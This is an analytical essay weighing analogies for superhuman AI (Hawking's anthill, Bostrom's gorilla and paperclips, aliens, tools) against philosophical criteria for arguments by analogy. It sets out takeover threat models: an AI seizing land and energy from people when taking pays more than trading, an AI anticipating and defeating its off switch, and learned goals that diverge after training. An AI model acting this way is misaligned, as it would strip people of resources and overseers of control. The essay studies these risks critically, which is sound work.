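# Ants, gorillas, paperclips, aliens and tools: which analogies for superhuman AI inform and which mislead

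## The five analogies and how to judge one

Superhuman AI, which many writers call superintelligence, is an AI system that outperforms the best humans at nearly all cognitive work. The AI industry is trying to build it. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) says that the leading companies' stated goal is AI general enough to do anything a human can do, and that systems well beyond human level are likely to follow quickly. AI may not become superhuman on any particular day. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, points out that machine abilities are too uneven for a single scale of intelligence, since a search engine has an excellent memory but can't plan, and a chess program is the reverse. In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) argues that by the time a system is general enough to be called superhuman, it will almost certainly already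 be far ahead of people in many areas.

Nobody has lived alongside a superhuman AI, so people explain it by comparing it with something they know. Five comparisons recur in books, interviews and public debate: humans and ants, humans and gorillas, a machine that makes only paperclips, the arrival of aliens, and a tool. In each analogy, the familiar case is called the source, and AI and its relation to people are the target.

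### The five in outline

The ant comparison concerns harm through indifference. Its best-known version comes from the physicist Stephen Hawking, in an October 2015 Reddit question-and-answer session that Tegmark (2015) reprinted in *Hawking Reddit AMA on AI*. When a teacher of AI asked how to talk to students about "evil AI", Hawking replied that the real risk is competence, not malice. Someone in charge of a hydroelectric project has nothing against ants, but if there is an anthill in the valley, the ants will drown. Max Tegmark, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, told the same story to Scientific American in *Max Tegmark on the Threat of a Robot Takeover*. The journalist Jonathan Cook (2026), in *Super-intelligent AI won’t kill us*, thinks it wise to assume that a superintelligence would have no more regard for people than people have for ants or spiders. Cook bases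 this on the gap in intelligence alone, whereas Hawking's example also involves a project that conflicts with the anthill.

The gorilla analogy is about control. The philosopher Nick Bostrom used it in the preface to his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. As Cocke paraphrases him in *How to Avoid the Fate of the Gorilla* (2026), the fate of gorillas depends more on humans than on the gorillas themselves. Joseph Carlsmith, in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), credits the name "the Gorilla Problem" to a 2019 book by Russell and the name "the second species argument" to Richard Ngo. In Edge's *Defining Intelligence*, Russell invites people to imagine being a gorilla and to ask whether their ancestors should have produced humans. By October 2026 the comparison had reached television reviews, with The Irish Times running *The Future with Hannah Fry on BBC Two* (2026) under a headline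 about whether AI could do to people what people did to gorillas by putting them in zoos.

In the paperclip story, which Bostrom also popularized, someone gives an extremely capable machine the single goal of making as many paperclips as possible. The machine uses every resource it can get to do this, at the expense of everything people care about. The story is meant to show that an extremely capable machine can have a worthless goal.

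In a 2014 article for The Independent, *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence*, Hawking, Russell, Tegmark and the physicist Frank Wilczek compared the arrival of superhuman AI to the arrival of aliens. If a superior alien civilisation sent the message "We'll arrive in a few decades," they wrote, humanity would hardly just tell the aliens to call when they got here and promise to leave the lights on. Yet they thought the world was treating AI more or less that way. They argued for preparation and complained that little serious research was under way outside a few non-profit institutes.

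The analogy of AI as a tool has no particular author. It comes from the ordinary way of talking about machines, in which a person uses a machine for some purpose and is responsible for the result. People who apply it to advanced AI usually want to show that AI does what its user directs and raises no questions of control beyond those raised by other machines. Others mention the analogy to reject it. In *Keep the Future Human* (2023), Anthony Aguirre denies that superhuman AI would be a tool for human use at all and describes it as "a second species of intelligence on Earth".

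### Arguments, metaphors and thought experiments

These five comparisons are all called analogies, but they serve different purposes. In an analogical argument, one reasons that because the source and target share some features, a further feature of the source, called the projected conclusion, also holds of the target. A metaphorical framing describes one subject in the vocabulary of another, and may influence a listener's judgement without stating an argument. A thought experiment is an imagined case used to test a general claim, not to make a prediction.

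The gorilla comparison is a fairly complete analogical argument. Russell has also made the argument without gorillas. He reasons that intelligence gives humans power over the world and over other species, that humans will build systems with superhuman intelligence, and that humans therefore face the problem of keeping power, forever, over entities more powerful than themselves. Once somebody states the general premise about intelligence and power, gorillas are just one piece of evidence for it. Speakers do not always state it. In *The Gorilla Is Not an Argument*, a complaint about political podcasts, Brock (2026) objects that the gorilla gives the listener "a picture of helplessness" and leaves out which capacities would put people in that position. The objection is fair when the comparison is used that way, because it is then a metaphor.

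Hawking's ant analogy can be used in two ways, which need different amounts of support. It can refute the claim that only a hostile machine could be dangerous. That claim assumes serious harm requires malice, and one anthill drowned by a hydroelectric project is a counterexample, whether or not AI resembles the engineer. The analogy can also be used to argue that a superhuman AI *would* treat people as the engineer treats ants. This argument is only as strong as the resemblance between the two cases.

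The paperclip story is a thought experiment used to counter the claim that a sufficiently intelligent system will arrive at decent goals by itself. It illustrates what Bostrom calls the orthogonality thesis, that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. The choice of paperclips is arbitrary. Russell, in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, mentions the known digits of pi as an alternative. He makes the same point with a self-driving car, which does not start refusing addresses divisible by 17 as its driving improves.

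The alien arrival analogy is slightly odd because it draws a practical conclusion from a fictional event, a message that nobody has received. The four physicists and computer scientists judge that people with decades of warning ought to start preparing now, and they apply that judgement to AI. Since the judgement about the aliens is about what would be sensible, readers can check it only against their own sense of what they would do.

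"Tool" is mostly a metaphorical framing. Someone who calls AI a tool assumes, without arguing for it, a division into makers, users and uses. The framing becomes an argument when someone draws a conclusion from it. Russell reports that AI researchers have seriously argued that since calculators are superhuman at arithmetic and have not taken over the world, there is no reason to worry about superhuman AI. He thinks this hardly merits refutation, but it has exactly the same form as the gorilla argument. If one is good and the other bad, the difference must lie in something other than their form.

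### How philosophers assess an argument by analogy

The form itself is simple. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* has it in three lines, with S for the source, T for the target and Q for the feature in dispute:

- S and T are known to be alike in some ways.
- Q is true of S as well.
- So Q, or something close to it, is true of T too.

At best, the premises of an argument by analogy lend some support to its conclusion without proving it. Philosophical work on these arguments has focused on when the premises provide that support.

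An example from pharmacology shows the parts of an analogy. In 1934 the pharmacologist Schaumann was testing synthetic compounds, chemically similar to morphine, for their effect on spasms. One of them, meperidine, made the tails of mice curl into an S, which researchers had seen only with morphine. Schaumann conjectured that meperidine might also share morphine's narcotic effects.

In 1966 the philosopher Mary Hesse proposed laying out arguments by analogy in two columns, one for the source and one for the target. Three terms that go back to John Maynard Keynes describe the rows. The positive analogy consists of the known similarities, the negative analogy of the known differences, and the neutral analogy of facts about the source for which nobody yet knows whether the target has a counterpart. The projected conclusion always comes from the neutral analogy.

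| | Morphine (source) | Meperidine (target) |
|---|---|---|
| Positive analogy | Characteristic chemical structure | Similar structure |
| Positive analogy | Curls the tails of mice into an S | Does the same |
| Negative analogy | Comes from the opium poppy | Comes from a laboratory |
| Neutral analogy | Relieves pain | Unknown in 1934 |

Hesse called the similarities and differences across the table horizontal relations. She called the relations within each column vertical. These hold inside a single domain, as when one property of morphine goes together with another.

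Counting rows is a poor way to judge the argument, because resemblances are easy to find and a real one may not support the conclusion. The practice has a long tradition, and John Stuart Mill held that every resemblance not known to be irrelevant adds some probability to the conclusion. But the philosopher Peter Achinstein noticed that "has the same colour as", said of swans, has the same logical properties as "is congruent with", said of line segments. Swans of one colour commonly gather in groups, but no one would infer from this resemblance that congruent line segments do too.

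The psychologist Dedre Gentner moved attention from features to relations. Gentner (2025) defines an analogy in *Analogy* as the same system of relations holding across two sets of elements, whether or not the elements are alike. When people compare an atom to a solar system, they compare how the parts of each are related, even though the two don't look alike. Some objections to the AI analogies are therefore weak, such as that a computer has no body or that humans are not insects. These are differences in surface features, but the ant and gorilla comparisons depend on a relation between a more capable party and a less capable one.

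To judge an analogy, one has to know which relations bear on the conclusion and in which direction, as well as which are shared. For example, researchers have found microbes in frozen Antarctic lakes, and one scientist took this as a reason to think there might be simple life on Mars. Antarctica is more like Mars today than Mars 3.5 billion years ago, which was probably warmer. A test based only on matching structure would therefore favour life on Mars now, but cold works against life, so the argument is stronger for the earlier Mars.

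Paul Bartha, the philosopher who wrote the Stanford article, developed a 2010 account to address this problem. (The article's assessment of rival theories is therefore not neutral, although its counterexamples hold independently of that account.) Bartha starts from the vertical relations and sets two conditions. First, the source must contain a clear connection between the shared features and the projected one (the prior association). Second, there must be reason to think that the same kind of connection could hold in the target (the potential for generalization). An analogy fails if there is a critical disanalogy, a difference that removes the reason the conclusion held in the source.

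Schaumann's conjecture meets both conditions. The curled tail had been seen only with morphine, so it was a plausible sign of whatever morphine does in the body. This was a correlation, not a known mechanism. Hesse, who wanted causal relations in the source column, might have hesitated over it, but Bartha allows it. Unlike morphine, meperidine originated in a laboratory, but that difference has no bearing on how the drug acts once a mouse has swallowed it. The analogy therefore gave Schaumann good reason to test meperidine as a painkiller, and the proof that it is an effective one came from tests on rats, rabbits, dogs and eventually humans.

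Heat provides an example of a critical disanalogy. Early theorists of heat conduction modelled heat as a flowing fluid, with great success. Physicists then discovered that heat, unlike a fluid, is not conserved. The theory of fluid flow relies on conservation throughout, so for Hesse the analogy was no longer acceptable, however many similarities remained.

Russell concedes in Edge that the gorilla and alien analogies "are not exact", because gorillas did not consciously design humans and people would not be designing the aliens. People do design AI. This difference is critical if designing a thing gives control over it, but otherwise it matters little.

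How strong an analogy needs to be depends on its purpose. Sometimes the aim is to make a conclusion more probable. Often it is only to show that an idea deserves to be taken seriously, which is all Darwin wanted from the analogy between the breeding of domestic animals and natural selection. An analogy that is useless for the first purpose can still be good enough for the second. Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* calls the species comparison "suggestive, but far from airtight". An analogy of that strength is a decent reason to investigate, though poor support for a forecast.

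The philosopher of science John Norton doubts that any of these schemes can separate good analogies from bad ones. He thinks there is no general logic of analogy, and that whether each inference holds depends on particular facts about the two systems. Bartha agrees that nobody has ever formulated an acceptable rule for valid analogical inference, but offers criteria in its place. Both views have much the same practical consequence for the AI analogies. We can use logic to identify the facts an argument depends on, such as whether intelligence is what gave humans their power over gorillas, but establishing those facts takes research by biologists, historians and people who study AI systems.

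### Fifty-five analogies and what they do to policy

An analogy can also have real effects even if it is unsound. In the Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like…*, Matthijs Maas, a researcher on law and AI, collected 55 analogies for AI from expert, official and public debate and sorted them into five groups: what AI is, how it works, how people relate to it, what people use it for, and its unintended effects.

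Maas's list includes some of the five comparisons but presents them differently. "Tool" is in the group about relations and raises policy questions about reliability and engineering. The entry for "alien" stresses inhumanity, incomprehensibility and deception, none of which the 2014 article needed for its argument about preparing in time. Most surprisingly, the AI is the animal in Maas's list, whereas humans are the animals in the ant and gorilla comparisons. Maas's animal is a creature of limited competence that may deserve some protection and for whose acts someone must be liable. Two people could therefore agree that AI is "like the relation between people and animals" and still recommend quite different laws.

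Maas argues that such framings influence which technologies people invent, how scholars study them, which issues reach the regulatory agenda, how policymakers frame those issues, and how legislatures and courts respond. The richest example for the tool comparison comes from the Soviet Union. In the 1950s, Marxist-Leninist philosophers rejected the analogy between man and machine, and the prevailing view in Soviet science came to be that computers were "tools to think with", not thinking machines. Research took other directions, and the Soviet Academy of Sciences did not recognise the label "AI" until 1987. The United States, by contrast, began a billion-dollar programme in 1983 to build machines that think.

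Other examples come from policy and the courts. The US military described the internet as cyber*space*, a domain of conflict like land, sea and air, and this supported the creation of a Cyber Command. Regulators who call AI systems "products" turn to product-safety law, which does not cover risks that arise during development. In copyright suits over AI image generators, the plaintiffs have called the generators collage tools that store compressed copies of other people's pictures. Some on the other side compare them to an art inspector who takes every possible measurement of a work but keeps no copy. If courts accept that comparison, the companies may well avoid liability.

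These cases make it likely that framings matter, but they do not show how much. Soviet philosophers were motivated by the Cold War as well as by their objections to the metaphor, and the US military had other reasons for wanting a role in cybersecurity. The Institute for Law & AI review documents which analogies people use and gives reasons to expect them to have an influence, but it does not measure how any of the 55 analogies affects people's judgement of AI.

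Maas also holds that a metaphor cannot really be wrong, only more tenuous or less suitable for some purpose, and uses "metaphor" and "analogy" more or less interchangeably because people seem to process the two in similar ways. This approach is reasonable for studying how analogies influence people, but too permissive for judging whether they are sound. Calling AI a "tool" may be neither true nor false if it is only a choice of word, but the argument "AI is a tool, so its users will always be able to direct it" has a conclusion that can be false.

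### Three questions

An assessment of any of the five therefore has to answer three questions.

1. Is the claim about the source true?
2. Does the link carry over to AI?
3. What does the analogy do to the people who hear it?

The gorilla analogy rests on a claim about its source, that humans hold power over other apes because of human intelligence, and the evidence on this is biological and historical. The paperclip story has no real source, so the question there is whether the imagined machine makes sense. We can judge whether the link carries over to AI partly by argument and partly by observing how today's capable AI systems behave. Only experiments, surveys and records of actual debates can show how an analogy affects its audience. The audience's reaction is not evidence on the other two questions, since a false comparison can still frighten people.

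An analogy *informs* people about a conclusion when its claim about the source is true, the link carries over to AI, and people who hear it come away with a more accurate view of that conclusion. It *misleads* them when they come away believing something that rests on a false claim about the source or on a link that does not carry over. The same analogy can inform people about one conclusion and mislead them about another. A listener may learn from Hawking's anthill that harm does not require malice, which is true, and may also conclude that people would be as helpless before a superhuman AI as ants are before a flood, which the story simply assumes. An analogy that changes no one's mind neither informs nor misleads. If a psychologist finds that the gorilla comparison makes people more worried about AI, whether it has informed or misled them still depends on whether the worry is justified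 and whether gorillas are a good reason for it.

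## The ant and gorilla comparisons as arguments

Ants appear in two arguments about AI. Hawking used them to show that a machine could do great harm without hating anyone. Others use them to make a much stronger claim, that a superhuman AI would not trade with humans.

### Hawking's anthill

Hawking's argument has two premises, that the engineer has no malice toward the ants and that the dam drowns them anyway. Both are hard to dispute, and it follows that serious harm doesn't require malice. The argument doesn't depend on ants being simple, since dam builders have flooded many villages without hating the villagers.

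The ant example assumes a conflict, because the dam and the anthill need the same valley. A warning about AI also needs a reason to expect one. In the question-and-answer session that Tegmark reprinted, a biologist asked Hawking why AI would come into conflict with people. Species compete because billions of years of selection have favoured those that reproduce most, the biologist wrote, and an AI has no such history. Hawking agreed that a designed AI could in principle have any drives or goals, but he thought that an extremely intelligent one would probably come to seek survival and resources as a step towards whatever goal it had. He credited this point to the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. It is now known as instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different final goals would seek similar means. If it is right, an AI could come into conflict with people over land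 or energy without anything like an animal's urge to spread.

The warning also assumes that the AI cares little or nothing about people. An engineer who cared about ants could move the anthill first, for a tiny fraction of the dam's cost. Hawking's story therefore illustrates what can happen when a capable party's plans conflict with the interests of a weak one it doesn't care about, but it gives no evidence that AI will be unconcerned. Hawking didn't treat the outcome as settled either. He asked his readers not to put humanity in the position of the ants, a request that makes sense only if people, unlike the ants, have a choice.

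### "We don't trade with ants"

When someone suggests that a powerful AI might trade with people instead of killing them, a common retort is "We don't trade with ants." Katja Grace (2023), of the research group AI Impacts, thinks that the reasoning behind it goes roughly like this:

1. Humans are so much bigger, stronger and cleverer than ants that ants have nothing to offer. Humans can take whatever ants have and do better whatever ants do.
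2. That is why humans don't trade with ants.
3. A superhuman AI would stand to humans as humans stand to ants.
4. So a superhuman AI would not trade with humans.

Grace thinks the first two premises are wrong. Ants could clean the insides of pipes and the outsides of skyscrapers, carry glue to a crack in a wall, keep other insects off crops, or leave people's kitchens. Humans can kill ants and take their dirt and crumbs, but they can't force ants to do any of these things.

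Grace also estimates what the work would cost. An ant eats about 2 milligrams a day, so a million ants need 2 kilograms of food, which costs around $3 if they accept sugar. She raises this to $5 to draw them away from foraging. A colony of meat ants takes weeks to strip a carcass. If it strips a 1.5-kilogram bandicoot in three weeks, it moves about 70 grams a day, which is probably more than the crumbs on the floor of a small cafeteria. Light cleaning by humans costs about $35 an hour in the United States, so a day's work by the colony would cost the same as eight or nine minutes of a cleaner's time. These numbers are guesses, and health rules might not allow ants to clean a cafeteria. But the ants would still be cheap even if the numbers were off by a factor of several, and sweeping floors is one of the jobs where ants have the least advantage over people.

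Grace argues that people don't hire ants because they can't communicate with them. Nobody can tell a colony what the job is or that it will get something in return, and an ant may lack the memory to keep a promise it made five minutes ago. Even a little communication would be enough for some trades. If people could tell a colony that it would get a plate of honey in the garden for leaving the house at once, both sides would gain.

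AI systems can communicate with people. By Bartha's test this is a critical disanalogy, because the barrier that prevents trade between humans and ants is missing between AI systems and humans. Ants' much lower intelligence may explain why they can't communicate, and so why we don't trade with them, but it doesn't follow that every large gap in intelligence has the same effect. Grace points out that a useful offer, such as "go over there and we won't kill you", needs none of the stronger party's difficult concepts. A human can understand it, however much more intelligent the speaker is.

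Grace concedes that the comparison also fails in the other direction. Ants can do many things that humans can't, whereas AI may eventually do everything better than humans can. She doubts that this has to happen as soon as AI becomes very powerful, and expects people to keep some niche uses for a while. But being useful for a while is not very reassuring, and even useful people may not be safe.

### When taking pays more than trading

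David Ricardo's principle of comparative advantage says that two parties can both gain from trade if each specialises in what it gives up least to produce, even if one of them is better at every task. This gives economists a reason to think that the less capable party can still earn a living by trade. People sometimes offer this as grounds for trusting powerful AI.

An example in *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* shows both the truth in this and the trouble with it. A person and an AI can each make hamburgers and cat videos, at these costs in energy:

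| | Person | AI |
|---|---|---|
| One hamburger | 10,000 joules | 5 joules |
| One cat video | 10,000 joules | 20 joules |

The AI is 2,000 times as efficient as the person at making hamburgers and 500 times as efficient at making videos, but both can still gain from trade, in line with Ricardo's principle. Suppose the person makes one video and swaps it for two hamburgers. The person uses 10,000 joules instead of the 20,000 needed to make the hamburgers. The AI uses 10 joules to make the hamburgers and receives a video that it would have needed 20 joules to make.

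The AI has gained 10 joules. If it had taken the person's 10,000 joules instead, it could have made 500 videos. Taking the energy is worth a thousand times as much to the AI as trading for what the person does with it.

An attempt to take the energy might fail, but if the AI would lose only the trade by failing, any chance of success above one in a thousand makes the attempt worthwhile on average. (The original post puts this threshold at one in fifty thousand, apparently without counting the trade the AI would give up.) Trade becomes the better choice only if the AI would lose more than 9,990 joules by taking the energy, through resistance, punishment or damage. Comparative advantage doesn't cause that loss, so something else has to protect the person's property before the AI will trade.

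This is easy to miss because most familiar examples of trade are between countries. Few countries are better than their neighbours at everything, and much of a country's wealth is in its people and infrastructure, which are hard to rebuild and control after a war. A government also has to persuade its own elites and population to fight. An AI might have none of these reasons to avoid seizing useful land and energy from people.

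Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, makes the same argument about sunlight. His essay *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* argues that a superintelligence that doesn't care about people wouldn't leave Earth its sunlight just because Earth intercepts less than half a billionth of the Sun's light. He compares expecting this to expecting the billionaire Bernard Arnault to hand over $77 because he has $170 billion. People could try to trade their work for the sunlight, but they would have to use it to produce more of what the AI wants than the AI could, which Yudkowsky thinks would be rather odd. He grants that 800 gigawatts, a fraction of the sunlight that falls on Earth, would run every human body if something wanted to run them. An AI with even a slight concern for people could therefore keep them alive while giving up almost nothing.

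The forum post *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* brings out another condition of Ricardo's principle, which is that traders must be able to refuse. Each trader gains compared with being left alone, so being left alone has to be an option. A dictator who conquers a country may still put everyone there to the work they do relatively best, and the conquered may still end up with nothing. Horses could never refuse. The principle also doesn't guarantee a living wage. It determines who should do which task to get the most output, as *On comparative advantage and AGI* points out, and the worker's pay may be less than the cost of food.

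The horse is an informative comparison because horses stayed useful for so long before machines replaced them. The historian Matthew Lowenstein, of the Hoover Institution, notes that early industrial technology was good for horses. Railways took over long journeys, but they also brought so many more passengers and so much more freight that people needed extra horses for short ones. Some observers had predicted that canals, railways or even bicycles would make the horse obsolete, and for decades they were wrong. Then trucks, tractors and better roads arrived, and the number of horses, ponies and donkeys in the United States fell from more than 25 million in 1920 to about 3 million by 1970. People were fond of horses, but they still stopped growing feed for them on land that had better uses. Unlike horses, people own the world's farmland and, so far, its AI systems. That protects people for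 as long as AI systems respect human ownership, or humans can enforce it.

The best reply to all this comes from the economist Henry Thompson. Thompson (2025), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, imagines an AI that wants zinc for making paperclips, cares nothing for people and is too strong for them to punish or escape. It still has a reason to restrain itself, because people who lose everything stop producing. Suppose the AI can seize all the zinc this year for a payoff of S, after which it gets only s a year from people with little reason to work. Or it can tax them and get T every year. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the value it places today on one unit of next year's income. Taxing is at least as good as seizing when

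T / (1 − δ) ≥ S + δs / (1 − δ), which simplifies to δ ≥ (S − T) / (S − s).

With S = 100, T = 30 and s = 5, for example, the AI taxes if δ is at least 0.74. Thompson expects a digital mind with no natural lifespan to be patient enough, and to rule as a "rational autocrat". People would survive under such a ruler, though they wouldn't live well. In Thompson's analysis, the worst outcome happens only if the AI is impatient and people can neither credibly punish it nor move to a rival AI.

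The mathematics is sound, but it depends on s being smaller than T, which means that the AI needs people to produce the zinc. If the AI can instead remove the people and work the mines with its own machines, so that s is 40, seizing yields more than taxing in the first year and every later year, whatever the value of δ. A patient AI has even more reason to seize, because it gives more weight to the gains in later years. Thompson does give a reason why the AI might still want human labour, which is that its computing power would be better used on difficult engineering than on zinc. But that reason covers only the AI's own time, not the land and energy that people use while they work.

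Thompson's bleakest case, in which the AI has only one opportunity to take anything, depends on the same assumption. People can then refuse to produce more than they need to live on until the AI pays in advance, since it can't steal zinc that nobody has mined. This works if robbing people at subsistence level isn't worth the trouble, but their fields might be worth taking. Thompson also suggests that people could pay an indifferent AI to stop a harmful project, much as ants might pay Hawking's engineer to build the dam elsewhere, but people would need to have something the AI wanted.

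"We don't trade with ants" is therefore a bad argument, though its conclusion could still turn out to be true. The comparison doesn't help to answer the two questions that matter: whether people remain the most profitable use of the resources they live on and, if they don't, whether anything stops the AI from taking those resources.

### The gorilla problem and the second species argument

In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, Russell uses gorillas to argue that, because intelligence gives humans their power, keeping power over more intelligent machines will be a problem. In a passage that Transpolitica's *The Control Problem* quotes, he says that around ten million years ago the ancestors of gorillas "created (accidentally, to be sure)" the lineage that led to humans, and that gorillas now have no future beyond the one that humans allow them. Russell concludes that there is a problem, not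 that people will fail to solve it, so his argument is easier to defend than many of its retellings.

The "second species" argument of Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, is more detailed. Ngo (2020), in *AGI safety from first principles*, claims that without a concerted effort to prevent it, there is a significant chance that:

1. People will build AIs that are much more intelligent than humans.
2. Those AIs will be autonomous agents that pursue large-scale goals.
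3. Their goals will conflict with human goals.
4. The development of such AIs will lead to them gaining control of humanity's future.

Gorillas don't appear in this list, but the comparison bears mostly on the fourth claim, because it is an example of a more intelligent species controlling the future of a less intelligent one. It isn't evidence for the second claim, that an AI will have large-scale goals of its own. Nobody thinks to ask this about humans, because they plainly have such goals. Ngo is most confident of the first claim, then the fourth, the third and the second, in each case assuming that the claims before it in the list are true. He worries that his arguments about AI goals rely too heavily on human psychology, and adds that humans succeeded because they had a relentless drive to survive and thrive as well as intelligence.

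The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith gives a much shorter version in a 2024 essay. Its single premise is that advanced AIs would be like a second, more powerful species on Earth, and its conclusion is "That's scary." He likes it as a way to explain the risk in two sentences but warns that the logic is "very far from airtight". His full case, in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, has six premises and doesn't rest on the comparison. The premises include that companies will have strong incentives to build AI systems that plan and understand the value of power, that safe systems will be much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive, and that some of the unsafe ones will take power from people altogether.

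In 2024 Grace and two colleagues set out the argument in AI Impacts' *Second species argument for AI x-risk* (existential risk). They argue that humans dominate other animals mainly because of superior cognitive abilities, so if another "species" with better abilities appears, people will no longer decide what happens, and most of what could have been good about the future will be lost. AI, they say, will be that species. Unlike Ngo's version, this one has a gap between losing control and losing most of what is valuable, which only a claim about what the AI wants can fill. An AI that cared about people might leave them with less control and much better lives.

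### Objections to the link between intelligence and control

AI Impacts lists three objections to the first step. One is that intelligence doesn't generally bring dominance among animals. Elephants are much more intelligent than moths, but it isn't clear that they dominate moths in any sense. Carlsmith had made a similar point about chimpanzees, which are much cleverer than mice but never controlled what happened to them. These examples refute the general rule that the more intelligent species controls the less intelligent one. It could still be true that control comes with the particular abilities humans have and chimpanzees mostly lack, such as long-range planning, science and large-scale cooperation. A defender of the gorilla problem can make this narrower claim instead, but then has to show that AI will have those abilities, not just that it will be more intelligent.

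The next objection is that "cognitive abilities" is a very broad term. A calculator is better than every human at sums, but it has no power over people, so being better at one mental task isn't enough to bring power. The objection applies less to superhuman AI, which would also be better than people at strategy and persuasion.

The remaining objection is that humans may dominate because they can communicate and store knowledge in culture and artefacts, not because individual humans are clever. Carlsmith notes that one human without education or help would plausibly do worse than a chimpanzee in many environments. How much of human power comes from culture is a question for biology and history, but whatever the answer, the objection doesn't show that humans would be safe from more capable AI. AI systems learn from the written record of human culture, and they can communicate with one another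 and build on each other's work. If culture is the source of power, the question is whether AIs could use it better than people do.

The philosopher Magnus Vinding draws a different conclusion from the importance of culture. In *Chimps, Humans, and AI* (2020), he argues that humans made two leaps that chimpanzees did not, to symbolic language and to technology that each generation improves, and that each leap can happen only once. A future AI could extend science and engineering, but it couldn't start them from nothing again. Vinding concludes that the gap between AI and humans will not be like the gap between humans and chimpanzees.

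Vinding supports this with chess, where Elo ratings predict how players will do against each other. A human beginner has a rating of about 300 and Magnus Carlsen's highest was 2882, while estimates for a perfect machine are around 3600. On this scale the best human is far closer to perfection than to a beginner. Vinding acknowledges that chess is only one game, and other kinds of work may have much higher ceilings. But even if the estimate is right and chess is typical, a gap of about 700 points would leave Carlsen with only about 1.5% of the points against the perfect machine. A player can therefore lose almost every game without being as far below the winner as a chimpanzee is below a human. This makes Vinding's objection stronger against the idea that AI would be incomprehensible to people than against the idea that it could defeat them.

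### Gorillas did not build humans

A more serious difficulty, which Russell concedes, is that gorillas didn't design humans. They also didn't train humans, test them or decide whether to release them, whereas AI companies do all of these things with their systems. And companies train these systems to be useful to people, while natural selection didn't shape humans to serve gorillas.

These differences mean that the gorilla comparison alone doesn't show that AI will push people aside. Gorillas lost control because humans became more capable and because nothing in human evolution gave humans a reason to put gorillas' interests first. The second cause doesn't automatically apply to AI, because people can try to give an AI such a reason. The differences don't weaken the conditional conclusion that if people build a more capable agent and fail to give it suitable goals, they may be unable to overrule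 it.

Defenders of the comparison reply that designing something doesn't guarantee control over it. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* concedes that people will control many aspects of how they build AI, but Carlsmith adds in a note that whether this control will be enough is a further question. Thompson describes two ways control could fall short. A developer may specify the wrong goal, or may specify the right one but the system may learn a different goal that happens to produce good behaviour during training and bad behaviour afterwards.

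Neither side has a good precedent, because superhuman AI would be both more capable than people and deliberately designed, and history offers no example of the two together. People have bred dogs, horses and cattle to serve them and have mostly kept control of the animals, but none of these animals can plan or learn as humans do. In the gorilla comparison, the newcomers are humans, who are more capable than gorillas, but nobody designed them.

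Designers also expect to be able to switch a machine off. In a 2015 talk that AI Impacts quotes, Bostrom responded by asking why chimpanzees or Neanderthals hadn't switched off humanity. Humans have an off switch too, he said, and mimed choking. But humans anticipate threats and plan around them, he argued, and a superintelligent agent would be better at it. This shows that an off switch can fail against a clever opponent, but not that an AI would be one, which again depends on its goals.

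In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer removes the disanalogy that ants never shaped humans. He supposes that ants could make humans do what ants want, in terms that ants understand. In one scenario, humans loyally build bridges and spear anteaters but never study disease, so they cannot help when the colonies start to die. In another, humans get their satisfaction from killing anteaters near the nest, so they breed anteaters on vast farms and release them beside the colonies, sometimes spearing them too late. The ants couldn't have foreseen this because they have no concept of a farm. Conitzer accepts that the comparison is "very much broken" as an account of where AI comes from, but he argues that even obedient servants may be of little use, or dangerous, if their masters lack the concepts to give good instructions.

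This is a better use of ants than the retort about trade, but it assumes that people would be as short of concepts as ants are. Vinding's argument about language counts against this assumption, because ants have no general ideas, whereas people can reason about physics, economics and game theory, and can describe in general terms the limits any intelligence would face. For much the same reason, the economist Robin Hanson, whom Vinding quotes, rejects the claim that future machines will be as incomprehensible to people as people are to goldfish. But someone can know the laws of physics and still fail to anticipate a particular invention. Similarly, a person who could understand the anteater farm once it was explained might not have thought to forbid it beforehand.

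### What the comparisons justify, and what they add

Hawking's anthill analogy justifies asking less about whether an AI is hostile and more about whether its plans leave room for people. It gives no grounds for expecting contempt, because the engineer in it does not despise the ants. Many listeners still hear "ants" and think of creatures too small to matter, and Cook expects a superintelligence to have no more regard for people than people have for insects. But human regard for animals does not closely follow the animals' intelligence, since people spend money to protect butterflies and yet eat pigs. A wide gap in intelligence between AI and humans would not by itself determine how much an AI cared about people.

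The gorilla comparison justifies caution before building something more capable than its makers. It is a good reason to expect AI companies to explain why their control would last, because they can't assume that the more capable party will defer to the less capable one. But it can't be used to estimate how likely that control is to fail. Carlsmith, who finds the comparison suggestive and takes the danger very seriously, at first put the chance of an existential catastrophe of this kind by 2070 at about 5%, and raised it to more than 10% in May 2022. Someone who hears only the comparison may think the result is certain, because the outcome for gorillas is already known.

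The word "species" also suggests a single rival with a common purpose. Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote in 2017 that if two species both want to be dominant and only one can be, they are going to have conflict. But AI systems from different companies may have different goals and compete with one another, and some may side with people. Vinding thinks the chimpanzee comparison encourages people to imagine one AI that suddenly outstrips humanity and to neglect slower changes in culture and institutions. Competition among AIs might help people by giving them somewhere else to go, as Thompson describes. It might also do nothing for them, since humans have never been united and gorillas have gained very little from those divisions.

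The comparison also suggests conflict, which Carlsmith regrets in his 2024 essay. He recalls one documentary about a diver who befriends an octopus and another about a man who lived among grizzly bears, trusted them, and was eaten by one. He wants people to approach a new kind of mind with curiosity as well as fear, though he doesn't think curiosity makes a bear less dangerous.

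## What biology and history show about intelligence and dominance

Elephants don't control moths, so the gorilla argument can't rest on a general rule that the more intelligent species ends up in control. Some animals even lose out to less intelligent ones. The forum post *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* points out that leopards sometimes kill chimpanzees, and that chimpanzees have neither got rid of the leopards nor reshaped the forest to suit themselves.

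Guam offers a more lopsided example. The brown tree snake reached the island around the end of the Second World War and killed off most of the native forest birds. It was a major reason the Mariana crow disappeared from Guam. Crows are close relatives of ravens, which perform about as well as great apes on tests of physical and social reasoning, according to *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills*. The snake succeeded because it hunted at night and the birds had no defence against it.

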